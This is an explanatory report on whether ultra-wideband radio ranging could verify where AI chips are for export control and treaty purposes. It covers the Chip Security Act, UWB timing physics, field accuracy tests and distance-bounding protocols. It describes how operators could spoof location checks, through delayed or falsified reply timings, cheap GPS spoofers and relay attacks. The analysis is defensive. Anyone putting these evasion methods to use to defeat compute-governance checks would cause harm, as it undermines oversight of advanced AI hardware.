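# Ultra-wideband ranging as a way to verify where AI chips are, and how far spoofing can defeat it

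## What a location check on AI chips has to prove

Location verification means checking where a device is by a method that its owner cannot easily fool. A government or an inspector could use it to confirm that AI accelerators, the processors (mostly data-centre GPUs) built to train and run AI models, are where their owners report them to be. Possible methods range from an inspector's visit to timing messages over the internet. Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio, which sends very brief pulses and measures distance from their time of flight, is a candidate because it can locate one device relative to another to within centimetres or decimetres. Whether that precision is useful depends on what the check has to prove and who might try to defeat it.

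Current interest in verifying chip locations comes mainly from export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise cautions that such figures are uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. Chip designers often sell through intermediaries (server makers, then distributors, then resellers), and each sale is a chance to divert the goods. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee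 on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with his company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress writes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a tracker follows the crate, so it is not much help once somebody has unpacked the servers.

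Verifying treaties is the other motive, though it is still hypothetical. If states agreed to limit advanced AI, each would want evidence about the others' chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that governments could try out the necessary methods on export controls first.

Even a perfectly accurate location check doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or could belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A location check would catch only the smuggled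 ones. Remote access needs other rules, such as the Commerce Department's November 2026 restrictions on chip sales to third-party data centres abroad, described by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

### Bounds, estimates and missing chips

Suppose a verifier sends a device a fresh random number and gets the correct reply after *t* seconds. No signal travels faster than light, so *ct*/2 is an upper bound on the distance to the device that replied, where *c* is the speed of light. The device is usually much closer, because part of *t* is taken up by processing and indirect routes.

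*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the rule for internet traffic as *D* = 200*T*, where *T* is the one-way time in milliseconds and *D* is the greatest possible distance in kilometres. The 200 is the distance in kilometres that light travels through optical fibre in a millisecond. Light travels about 300 km in that time in a vacuum, so a verifier that wants a limit nobody can beat has to use 300 instead.

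To estimate a device's position, the verifier combines response times measured from several known locations, corrects for expected delays, and computes the device's most probable position. This estimate is weaker evidence against cheating than a distance bound, even though it looks more informative, because someone who delays the reply can shift the estimated position, whereas the same delay only loosens a bound.

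Many location claims can be checked with only an upper limit on the chip's distance from a known point, without finding its exact position. Seoul and the Chinese port of Qingdao are about 600 km apart. If a trusted server in Seoul gets a correct reply in under 4 milliseconds round trip, the chip is less than 600 km away, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it cannot be in Qingdao. Similarly, a trusted radio in a server hall could show that the replying device is within 20 metres of it.

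An upper bound on distance cannot show that a chip is far from a given place, because a slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one that delayed its answer. To prove that a chip is outside China, a verifier should therefore have its equipment close to the chip's supposed location. Location estimates are most useful when nobody knows where to start looking, as with stolen chips.

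A location check covers only chips that the verifier already knows about and that reply. It can't show that there are no undeclared chips. If a treaty allowed a site ten thousand accelerators, the operator, meaning whoever runs the data centre and physically controls the chips, could present ten thousand, pass every test, and keep another two thousand in the building next door.

Export enforcement suffers less from this gap. The exporter knows what it sold, and a chip that stops replying gives investigators a lead, though an ambiguous one, since a chip in a warehouse is silent too. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are at a site only if they have a record of which chips should be there, and BIS's records are poor for this purpose. Licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today. The ordinary record-keeping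 rules do not cover inventory logs, which only companies in the Data Center Validated End User programme have to maintain, with reports twice a year.

Brass and Aarne at IAPS want to pair location checks with a central chip registry. They expect this to make spoofing at scale substantially harder, but it would do nothing about chips that were never registered, which could be the ones that matter most to a treaty inspector.

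### Country, site and rack

How precise the measurement has to be depends on the scale of the question.

| Scale | Question | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Has the chip gone to a forbidden country? | Hundreds of kilometres; 100 km or better near some borders |
| Site | Is it at the declared data centre? | A few kilometres to pick out a large cluster; hundreds of metres to separate neighbouring sites |
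| Room or rack | Is it in the declared hall, or the declared cabinet? | Metres for a hall; well under a metre for a cabinet |

Checking which country a chip is in is hardest near borders. IAPS gives the examples of Gdańsk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart, and Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, which are about 300 km apart. Brass and Aarne put the error of network timing at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method, so it can settle only some of these cases. At the scale of a site, they think detecting large clusters becomes impractical once the error exceeds several kilometres. GPS is accurate enough for that, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and an adversary can fake them cheaply.

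UWB has no obvious rival among remote methods for checking which rack a chip is in. An inspector with a floor plan and a list of serial numbers might want to confirm between visits that the machines have not moved. Data-centre cabinets stand side by side and are commonly about 60 cm wide, so an error of a metre can place a chip in the wrong one.

A UWB measurement locates a chip only relative to an anchor, a radio whose position the verifier believes it knows. If the operator has shipped the anchors abroad along with the servers, every measured distance in the room can still be accurate to the decimetre while the chips are in the wrong country. Anyone who uses UWB to verify which country or site a chip is in therefore has to establish the anchors' positions by some other means.

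### Who might cheat

Brass and Aarne sort operators into three classes, a scheme that they take from Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024).

- **Minimally adversarial** operators spend little on cheating and are very averse to discovery. The example in IAPS is a US technology company under domestic regulation, for which basic security is enough.
- **Covertly adversarial** operators will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. Brass and Aarne have in mind international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to adversarial governments. They think this class calls for exceptionally secure software or hardware.
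- **Openly adversarial** operators have great resources and do not care who finds out, as with a rogue state or its intelligence service. Here Brass and Aarne ask for provably secure technology.

In this scheme, an adversary's fear of discovery matters as much as its money. A check that catches one cheat in five could well deter a company that depends on its export licence, but it would not deter a state that has already decided to break the rules. Brass and Aarne place the harder cases of treaty verification in the openly adversarial class, but a state that wanted to keep a treaty in force while breaking it would behave more like a covert cheat, probably a very well-funded one.

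Cheap location checks fail even against attackers with small budgets. One research team built a working GPS spoofer for about $200, and another demonstration, which cost under $120, fooled a device that locates itself from nearby networks. People who cheat covertly may go to much more trouble. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that men connected with the server maker Super Micro had set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.

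An operator can attack a location check by blocking it, so that the chip doesn't respond, or by spoofing it, so that the chip appears to be elsewhere. Spoofing is harder when the chip has to appear in a particular place. In the IAPS examples, a Russian company with chips in Kaliningrad has to make them appear in or near Gdańsk, while a Chinese company may only need its chips to appear somewhere outside China.

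### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement for location verification is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, possibly including periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

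In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They never put that in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

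The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version the same month. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its wording, under which Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. By late June that phrase had changed. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) keeps the one-year deadline but requires the mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" of an assessment that Commerce would carry out first. Commerce would start the assessment on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. The requirement's strength would depend heavily on what the assessment recommends.

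The June text recognises periodic on-site audits, periodic confirmation by a trusted company (usually one with US headquarters) that it still controls all its chips, and "ping-based" checks, in which a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) times the chip's replies. It also recognises any other mechanism that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. The legal test therefore concerns which country a chip has gone to, not which room or rack it is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

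Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to a chip product's hardware. Building a UWB radio into an accelerator would be such a change. A UWB system in the building might still qualify under the open-ended category, or Commerce might consider one when it reviews possible enhancements two years after enactment. But software that exchanges timed messages with a server fits the text much more easily.

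The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and the text of the package was due within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking *or* inventory monitoring. If the final text keeps that choice, Commerce could satisfy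 the law without measuring distance. Nvidia has announced that it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to run its tracking software.

### The published record on ultra-wideband

No published scheme appears to use UWB to verify where AI accelerators are, and two policy reviews of ways to check a chip's location don't include short-range radio. Avellar and Grunewald discuss six methods, including export paperwork, site visits, video inspections, random demands to send a chip back, and network timing. CSET's researchers assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory tools and three kinds of geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and network timing met all four criteria.

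Brass and Aarne briefly considered short-range radio before setting it aside. Their examples are NFC, the technology in contactless payment cards, and RFID, which is in electronic passports. These work over about 1 cm to 100 metres, so somebody would have to install beacons next to the chips in every relevant data centre before any checking could start. They say such systems might still become useful if there were already an agreement to use them universally and if the beacons could prove their identity and state more securely.

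The objection concerns deployment, not what UWB measures. It applies fully to UWB, because somebody also has to install UWB anchors in the building and trust them. An ordinary RFID reader detects that a tag is close enough to respond, while a UWB anchor times the signal to get a distance. For export control, where chips scatter through resellers to buyers who have not agreed to anything, the deployment problem looks nearly insurmountable. The exception would be something like a treaty, under which states might accept inspectors' equipment in declared halls and inspectors would need to know which room or rack a chip is in. UWB would then have to work in buildings that belong to the most capable adversaries on Brass and Aarne's list.

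## How ultra-wideband radio turns flight time into distance

A radio system has to measure distance to within about 30 cm to tell one 60 cm server cabinet from the next. Radio waves travel at the speed of light and cover 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). UWB systems usually time a round trip and halve it, so a one-nanosecond error in the round trip shifts the measured distance by 15 cm.

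Two-way ranging needs no shared clock, but the simpler method of timing the signal one way does. In one-way timing, an anchor records when it sends a message, and the radio attached to the server, usually called a tag, records when the message arrives. The difference gives the flight time only if the two clocks agree to within a nanosecond, and quartz clocks drift apart too fast for that. A typical crystal runs up to 20 parts per million (ppm) fast or slow, the tolerance in IEEE 802.15.4, the standard that covers UWB ranging. With one crystal at each extreme, the distance can be wrong by 12 km one second after the last synchronisation, according to *Clock Error Analysis of Common Time of Flight based Positioning Methods* (von Tschirschnitz, Wagner and colleagues, 2019). Some UWB systems avoid this problem by using cables to keep all the anchors synchronised.

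### Why the band is so wide

NIST, the US standards institute, describes a UWB signal as one that occupies more than 500 MHz of radio spectrum, or more than 20% of its centre frequency. A wide band allows short pulses, because a pulse can't be much shorter than one divided by its bandwidth. Most UWB channels are 499.2 MHz wide (Leu, Camurati and colleagues, *Ghost Peak*, 2021), so a pulse lasts about 2 nanoseconds, in which time the signal travels 60 cm. By the same rule, a pulse on a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel lasts about 50 nanoseconds, long enough for the signal to travel 15 metres.

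The timing error can be much shorter than the pulse. A receiver can record when the signal rises past a set level, and noise shifts that moment less when the rise is steeper. If the noise is 5% of the pulse's height, it shifts the crossing by very roughly 5% of the rise time, which is 0.1 nanoseconds (3 cm) for a pulse that rises over 2 nanoseconds and 2.5 nanoseconds (75 cm) for one that rises over 50.

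Short pulses also help a receiver separate the direct signal from reflections. Suppose a tag is 10 metres from an anchor, and a metal wall runs parallel to the line between them, 3 metres to one side. The signal that bounces off the wall travels 11.7 metres and arrives 5.5 nanoseconds after the direct one. Pulses lasting 2 nanoseconds would arrive separately, but pulses lasting 50 nanoseconds would overlap. Gentile and Kik, in *An Evaluation of Ultra Wideband Technology for Indoor Ranging*, consider UWB promising indoors both for this fine time resolution and because its lower frequencies can penetrate walls.

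Because its band is so wide, UWB overlaps with frequencies that other services use, so regulators limit it to very low power. The DW1000, a common UWB chip, transmits about 0.04 milliwatts across its whole 500 MHz channel, going by the figures in Qorvo's *Sources of Error in DW1000 Based Two-Way Ranging (TWR) Schemes* (2024). In the mode that iPhones use, a single pulse is too weak for the receiver to read in most surroundings. The sender therefore transmits a long pattern of pulses that the receiver knows in advance, and the receiver looks for the whole pattern.

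### Two-way ranging

The simplest version is single-sided two-way ranging. Anchor A sends a message to tag B and measures the time until B's reply arrives, *R*₁. B measures how long it took to answer, *D*₁. The time of flight in one direction is then

*T* = (*R*₁ − *D*₁) / 2

and the distance is *cT*, where *c* is the speed of light.

A signal takes 33 nanoseconds to travel 10 metres. If B takes 300 microseconds to answer, its delay *D*₁ is about nine thousand times as long as the flight time *T*, so a tiny relative error in measuring *D*₁ can add up to more than *T*. If B's clock runs 20 ppm slow compared with A's, it loses 6 nanoseconds over those 300 microseconds, and A subtracts 6 nanoseconds too little. Half of that error ends up in *T*, which makes the tag seem 0.9 metres farther away than it is. If B's clock runs fast by the same amount, the tag seems 0.9 metres nearer.

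In general, if *a* and *b* are the fractional errors of the two clocks, the error in the distance is approximately

½ × *c* × (*a* − *b*) × *D*₁.

Von Tschirschnitz and colleagues get an error of 6 metres per millisecond of reply delay when the two crystals are at opposite ends of the permitted range. A can reduce this error if it can measure how far B's clock frequency differs from its own, but adding a third message reduces it more.

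In double-sided two-way ranging, A answers B's reply. B can then time a round trip of its own, *R*₂, while A measures its own delay before answering, *D*₂. The straightforward way to use the four figures is to average the two round trips:

*T* = (*R*₁ − *D*₁ + *R*₂ − *D*₂) / 4.

If B's clock is slow, it understates B's delay, which makes the distance from A's round trip too long. But the same slow clock also understates B's own round trip, which makes the distance from that one too short. When both devices wait equally long before answering, the two errors cancel almost exactly. Otherwise an error remains that depends on the difference between the delays:

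¼ × *c* × (*a* − *b*) × (*D*₁ − *D*₂).

With clocks 20 ppm apart and delays that differ by 10 microseconds, that is 1.5 cm.

Equal delays are awkward to arrange, because each chip has its own schedule. A formula that von Tschirschnitz and colleagues credit to Neirynck and others does away with the need for them:

*T* = (*R*₁ × *R*₂ − *D*₁ × *D*₂) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *D*₁ + *D*₂).

With perfect clocks, this gives exactly the time of flight, since *R*₁ is *D*₁ + 2*T* and *R*₂ is *D*₂ + 2*T*. It also works well with imperfect clocks. Each product in the numerator contains one time from A's clock and one from B's, so clock errors multiply both products by the same factor, and subtracting one from the other no longer leaves a large remainder. The only error left is at most 20 ppm of the distance, or 2 millimetres in 100 metres.

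The table compares the three calculations for two devices, A and B, 10 metres apart. A's clock is perfect and B's is off by 20 ppm. B replies after 300 microseconds and A after 500.

| Calculation | Messages | Error in the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sided | 2 | 0.9 m |
| Double-sided, averaged | 3 | 0.3 m |
| Double-sided, with products | 3 | 0.1 mm |

This assumes that each clock keeps a steady rate during the exchange. Battery-powered tags often switch their crystals off between measurements to save energy, and a crystal's frequency fluctuates by roughly half a part per million while it warms up. Qorvo estimates that the extra error is unlikely to exceed 2 cm if the reply delay is 10 milliseconds. A tag powered by the server could leave its crystal running.

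No formula can remove noise in the timestamps. *Precise Ranging* (2024) points out that the correction for clock drift is calculated from noisy timestamps, so it adds some noise to the result.

The DW1000 also measures distances as too short when the signal is strong and too long when it is weak. Qorvo's figures for this error at one common setting range from about 20 cm short to 11 cm long. At 2 metres in the open, the chip's uncorrected distance is almost 19 cm short. Qorvo's demonstration software fixes this with a table that gives a correction for each measured distance, which works because distance determines signal strength when nothing is in the way. In a server hall, a steel panel could weaken the signal from a nearby tag, and the software would then apply the wrong correction.

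### Finding the first path

The formulas depend on the arrival time of the signal that came straight from the other device. Indoors, the receiver picks up that signal mixed with copies that bounced off walls, ceilings and equipment, an effect called multipath.

To separate the paths a signal took, the receiver slides the pulse pattern it expects along the recorded signal and calculates how well the two match at each delay. If *g* is the expected pattern and *s* the recorded signal, the match at delay *t* is the sum of *g*(*m*) × *s*(*m* + *t*) over all positions *m* in the pattern (strictly, with the complex conjugate of *g*). A plot of the match against *t* is an estimate of the channel impulse response, which is what would have arrived if the sender had transmitted one very short pulse. Each path appears as a peak, whose height shows how strongly the signal arrived by that path.

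The direct path produces the earliest peak, but often not the highest. A person or a cabinet in the way can weaken the direct signal until a reflection from the ceiling is much stronger. Receivers therefore tend to find the highest peak and then search backwards within a limited window for a smaller, earlier one. A threshold determines whether the receiver treats a small peak as a faint direct signal or as noise. If the threshold is too high, the receiver misses the direct path and reports a distance that is too long, but lowering it too far sometimes makes the receiver mistake noise for the signal and report a distance that is too short.

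A longer pulse pattern makes the choice easier because the receiver can add up more energy, but each measurement then takes more time and power. Leu and colleagues note that the standard does not specify how a receiver should find the arrival time, and that the makers of the chips they tested keep their methods secret. Every measured distance depends on the arrival time, so an inspector who buys commercial chips can't easily check how they find it.

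Obstacles bias the measured distance. Radio waves travel through a material such as concrete at less than half their speed in air, so a 20 cm concrete wall makes the other device seem roughly 25 cm farther away. An obstacle may also weaken the direct signal so much that the receiver locks on to a reflection instead. In the earlier example, a tag 10 metres away would then appear to be 11.7 metres away if both messages reflected off the metal wall, or about halfway between those distances if only one did. A continuous sheet of metal lets no useful signal through, so any signal that arrives must have come through a gap or around the edge.

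Better clocks and extra messages do not reduce the errors caused by blocked paths. *On-device Detection of Wearer-induced NLOS on Chest-worn UWB Tags* (2026), which covers signals blocked by the wearer's body ("NLOS" stands for non-line-of-sight), reports that these errors can reach several metres with any form of two-way ranging. Clock errors are negligible by comparison.

Averaging many measurements doesn't help much either, because a reflected path is always longer than the direct one, which makes the errors lopsided. In the experiment behind *Gaussian Variational Inference with Non-Gaussian Factors for State Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a wheeled robot with four tags around four anchors, and placed metal, wood and foam near some of the anchors. The range errors were strongly skewed, whereas plain random noise would have scattered them evenly on both sides of the true value.

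### Measured accuracy

In the *Ghost Peak* experiments, Leu and colleagues used UWB to measure distances between iPhones and several other devices, including AirTags, a HomePod speaker and development boards from two chip makers. The normal error was 10 to 20 cm. The devices were indoors, 5 to 15 metres apart, in line of sight and with their antennas facing each other. The researchers chose these easy conditions so that stray reflections would not confuse their security tests.

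Tests in an industrial hall in Torgau, Germany, show how obstacles affect UWB ranging. For *Evaluation of Grid-based Uncertainty Propagation for Collaborative Self-Calibration in Indoor Positioning Systems*, Schwarzbach and Jung (2025) put 12 UWB radios on tripods in an area of 44 by 30 metres, measured about 132,000 distances by two-way ranging, and compared them with positions from an optical surveying instrument.

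| Line of sight | Share of measurements | Median error | Mean error | 75% of errors below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 76.3% | 0.21 m | 0.28 m | 0.29 m |
| Blocked | 23.7% | 0.69 m | 3.78 m | 3.79 m |

Half of the blocked measurements were accurate to within 70 cm, but some errors were large enough to raise the mean error to nearly 4 metres. Schwarzbach and Jung regard the obstruction as moderate because equipment and parts of the building mostly blocked only part of the path between the radios. For severe blockage by metal, they cite errors of more than 10 metres.

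Schwarzbach (2026), in *Descriptor*, published a larger set of recordings made in the same hall in 2025, including the static measurements from the obstructed layout. The median error across pairs was 0.27 metres in a mostly clear layout and 0.28 metres in the obstructed one. Schwarzbach notes that both figures are close to the constant offset caused by antenna delay, the time a signal spends between the chip and the air. Calibration can remove most of this offset because it is nearly the same for every pair.

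The large errors are harder to deal with. In the obstructed layout, six pairs of radios were typically off by 5 metres or more. All six had a blocked line of sight, but so did many pairs that were accurate to within a metre, so an inspector who knows the path is blocked still can't tell how large the error is. Even in the mostly clear layout, one pair's readings were between 4.0 and 5.8 metres too long in every session.

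In *Testing Scenario for Comparison of Real-time Locating System in Automotive Manufacturing* (2024), Krugh, Waldherr and colleagues tested four commercial UWB systems in a full-scale replica of a car assembly line, with antennas 3 metres above the floor. The vendors installed and calibrated their own equipment, and the researchers asked them to switch off any smoothing. The tags then stood still for 23 minutes, and each produced about 10,000 position estimates. At six of the eight reported tag locations, 95% of the estimates fell within 15 to 24 cm of the true position, compared with 40 and 89 cm at the other two.

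At the worst location, the average position was 89 cm off, yet half of the readings lay within 6 cm of that average, so their steadiness gave no sign of the error. Krugh and colleagues also describe tests with tags under an aluminium plate and inside up to five layers of foil, but they left those results for a later paper.

The best evidence from server rooms is old. Udar, Kant and colleagues (2007), in *Ultra Wideband Channel Characterization and Ranging in Data Centers*, measured UWB signals in a working server room and reported an accuracy of a "fraction of a meter". *Asset Localization in Data Centers Using WUSB Radios*, the follow-up by Udar, Kant and Viswanathan (2008), reports an accuracy of 5 to 65 cm, with a standard deviation below 32 cm over distances of a few metres. They timed the strongest signal rather than the first to arrive, so a modern receiver might do better.

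Udar and colleagues wanted to find each server's exact slot in a rack. A standard rack has 42 slots, each about 4.5 cm high, and the raw distances were far too coarse to tell them apart. The team proposed comparing the measured distances with those expected for each slot and picking the best match, which gave low error rates in simulations. The simulations assumed a clear line of sight and unbiased errors, which is optimistic for a room full of steel cabinets. The plan also relied on wireless USB radios, which the team expected future servers to have built in, but wireless USB never caught on.

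No newer measurements from server rooms appear to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The results from Torgau are probably the closest substitute for measurements in a hall of modern AI racks, with their dense cabling, closed doors and liquid-cooling pipes, but results in a packed hall could easily be worse.

### The Livermore test for warhead custody

Arms-control researchers took an interest in UWB long before anyone proposed to track AI chips. Nekoogar and Dowla (2010), in *Performance Evaluation of State-of-the-Art Commercial UWB RFID Systems*, tested two products at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Tags on warheads and their components would let inspectors follow them from the start of dismantlement to final disposal. Ordinary radio tags worked poorly around metal, and strong radio signals near nuclear explosives were also a concern.

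The hardware is from an earlier generation. One system, Sapphire DART from Multispectral Solutions, used transmit-only tags rated at 1 watt. The other, from Ubisense, used 1-milliwatt tags and combined differences in the signal's arrival time with its angle of arrival. Neither used the two-way ranging described above, so the results are more relevant to UWB location in general than to any present-day chip.

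To test accuracy, Nekoogar and Dowla put four readers in the corners of a room of about 6 by 11 metres, with desks and laboratory equipment covering a third of the floor. Sapphire DART located tags to within 30 to 60 cm and Ubisense to within 15 to 30 cm. They tested range outdoors, in a long straight passage between two three-storey buildings, by carrying a tag away from a single reader until the signal stopped. With a clear line of sight, Sapphire DART reached 107 metres and Ubisense 64 metres, but updates began to slow at about 90 and 53 metres respectively.

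In the tests, a tag on the face of a metal container was located as accurately as one on its own. But the readers still had line of sight to the tag, and the antenna in the Ubisense model faced away from the surface it was attached to. The tests show that a tag can work on the outside of a metal box, which is useful for servers, but they don't show whether it would work inside or behind one.

Nekoogar and Dowla then wrapped tags in aluminium foil. Both systems picked up the signal after one to four seconds. The researchers could not explain the delay, but they suspected that the pulses were escaping through small cracks and openings in the foil. As the cracks got finer, the weaker Ubisense tag became hard to detect, while the 1-watt tag's signal still got through. The test checked whether the readers could detect a wrapped tag, so it provides little evidence of how accurately they could locate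 one.

Nekoogar and Dowla were impressed by the results but did not think either product was ready for warheads. They wanted longer range and readers that did not need cables, and recommended a custom design. These limits would probably matter less to a data-centre inspector, since a server hall already has plenty of cabling and the anchors could be a few metres from the racks.

### Honest and dishonest devices

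The people running these tests all wanted the distances to be right, so the accuracy figures cover only the error to expect when every device works as designed and nobody interferes. An attacker can cause much larger errors. The iPhones in *Ghost Peak* normally measured to within 20 cm, yet an attacker's cheap transmitter could make two devices 12 metres apart seem to be touching in a small share of attempts. A tag can also change its apparent distance by lying about its reply delay, because every two-way formula above subtracts the delay that the tag itself reports.

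Natural errors make it harder to spot deliberate ones. If the verifier only needs an upper limit on distance, readings that are too short are the dangerous ones, because they can place a chip inside a boundary when it is outside. Blocked paths mostly make readings too long, which only loosens the limit. But a strong signal can shorten the measured distance by 20 cm, and a fast clock in single-sided ranging can shorten it by nearly a metre. The verifier has to allow for those errors when setting the boundary.

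Confirming that a server is in its declared rack is harder, because errors in both directions count. In Torgau's obstructed layout, an inspector who treated every discrepancy of 5 metres as cheating would have accused six of the 66 honest pairs of radios, but ignoring such discrepancies would have meant missing a server that somebody had moved by 5 metres. A missing measurement is also ambiguous. In the mostly clear layout, one radio never produced a distance, though several others seemed to have an unobstructed view of it, and nobody recorded why.

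## Distance bounding when the device itself may cheat

Ordinary two-way ranging does not verify the tag's reply delay, *D*₁. If tag B reports a delay 100 nanoseconds longer than the real one, anchor A calculates a distance 15 metres too short.

Double-sided ranging has the same weakness. B supplies both its delay, *D*₁, and its round trip, *R*₂, and A can check only their sum, which should equal A's round trip plus its delay, *R*₁ + *D*₂. The distance depends on how that sum divides between *D*₁ and *R*₂, which A cannot measure. Even if the devices agree on a fixed delay beforehand, an operator might modify the tag to answer sooner.

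A cautious verifier could ignore everything B reports and treat the whole round trip as flight time. The bound is then *cR*₁/2, so every microsecond B spends answering adds 150 metres to it. The tag in the earlier worked example was 10 metres away but took 300 microseconds to reply, so A could conclude only that it was within about 45 km. A UWB signal would normally fade out long before 45 km, but an operator can carry it farther by cable or over another radio link.

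Distance-bounding protocols reduce this slack by giving the prover a timed task so simple that an honest device can do it in nanoseconds. The correct answer depends on the verifier's message, so a device that answers before the message arrives can only guess.

### Brands and Chaum's protocol

*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) described the first protocol of this kind. The verifier sends random bits one at a time, and the prover has to answer each immediately with a single bit. A few logic gates can produce that answer, whereas a digital signature can take a small device many milliseconds, so the slow cryptography happens before and after the timed part.

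1. The prover picks *n* random bits, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the verifier can't read the bits yet, and the prover can't change them later.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge bit, *q*₁, and starts a timer.
3. The prover immediately returns *r*₁ = *q*₁ ⊕ *m*₁, and the verifier stops the timer. The symbol ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ.
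4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining bits.
5. The prover opens the commitment and signs the full list of challenges and replies.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the replies and the times.

If the slowest of the *n* round trips took *t* seconds, the prover is at most *ct*/2 away. The verifier has to use the slowest time because a cheating prover can shorten a round trip by guessing the response before the challenge arrives, and each guess has a 50% chance of being correct. If the verifier used the fastest time or the average, a few lucky guesses would make the prover appear closer than it is. With the slowest time, the prover has to guess early and correctly in every round to do this.

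Suppose the honest prover is in another building and an attacker has put a device next to the verifier. The device can guess each reply, with a half chance of being right. Alternatively, it can question the prover in advance with made-up challenges, work out *m*ᵢ from each answer, and then answer all the real challenges correctly. But the prover's signature will then cover the made-up challenges, and the verifier will accept the signature only if they all match the real ones. Either way, the chance of success is (1/2)ⁿ, which for 64 rounds is 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰.

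A dishonest prover has the same chance, because it has committed to *m*ᵢ in advance and doesn't know the right reply until it sees the challenge. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) also describes a version without the commitment, in which the prover replies with random bits of its own and signs everything at the end. That version stops an outsider, but a dishonest prover could send each bit before the challenge arrived and nobody would notice.

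### Hancke and Kuhn's protocol

Hancke and Kuhn designed a protocol for cheap RFID tags, which draw their power from the reader and compute slowly. In their protocol, the verifier and the prover share a secret key.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a number that it never uses again. In one version, the prover sends a nonce as well.
2. Each side feeds the key and the nonces into the same pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They split the output into two lists of *n* bits.
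3. The verifier sends a random challenge bit and starts a timer. If the challenge is 0, the prover returns the next bit from the first list, and if it is 1, the next bit from the second. The prover discards the bit that it didn't use.
4. After *n* rounds, the verifier compares the replies with its own copy of the lists and checks the times.

With the lists 1001 and 0111, for example, the challenges 0, 1, 0, 0 produce the replies 1, 1, 0, 1. The prover only has to look up one bit for each challenge and doesn't have to sign anything afterwards.

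An outsider who questions the prover in advance, guessing each challenge, does better here than against Brands and Chaum's protocol. Half the time, the guess is right and the attacker already has the correct reply. The other half, the prover has discarded the correct reply, but the attacker can still guess it correctly half the time. The attacker therefore succeeds in each round with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and in all *n* rounds with probability (3/4)ⁿ.

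For 64 rounds, this comes to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 99 million. An attacker who tried once a second would succeed about once every three years and leave a long trail of failures. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol needs 155 rounds to match the security of 64 rounds of Brands and Chaum's.

These odds assume that an attacker can question the prover only once with the same nonces. An attacker who could do so twice, with opposite challenges, would learn both lists. If the prover adds its own fresh nonce each time, the lists change, so a second run doesn't help.

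A dishonest prover working alone also has a (3/4)ⁿ chance of succeeding, but for a different reason. It knows both lists. In about half of the rounds they contain the same bit, so it can send that bit early without knowing the challenge. In the other rounds it has to guess.

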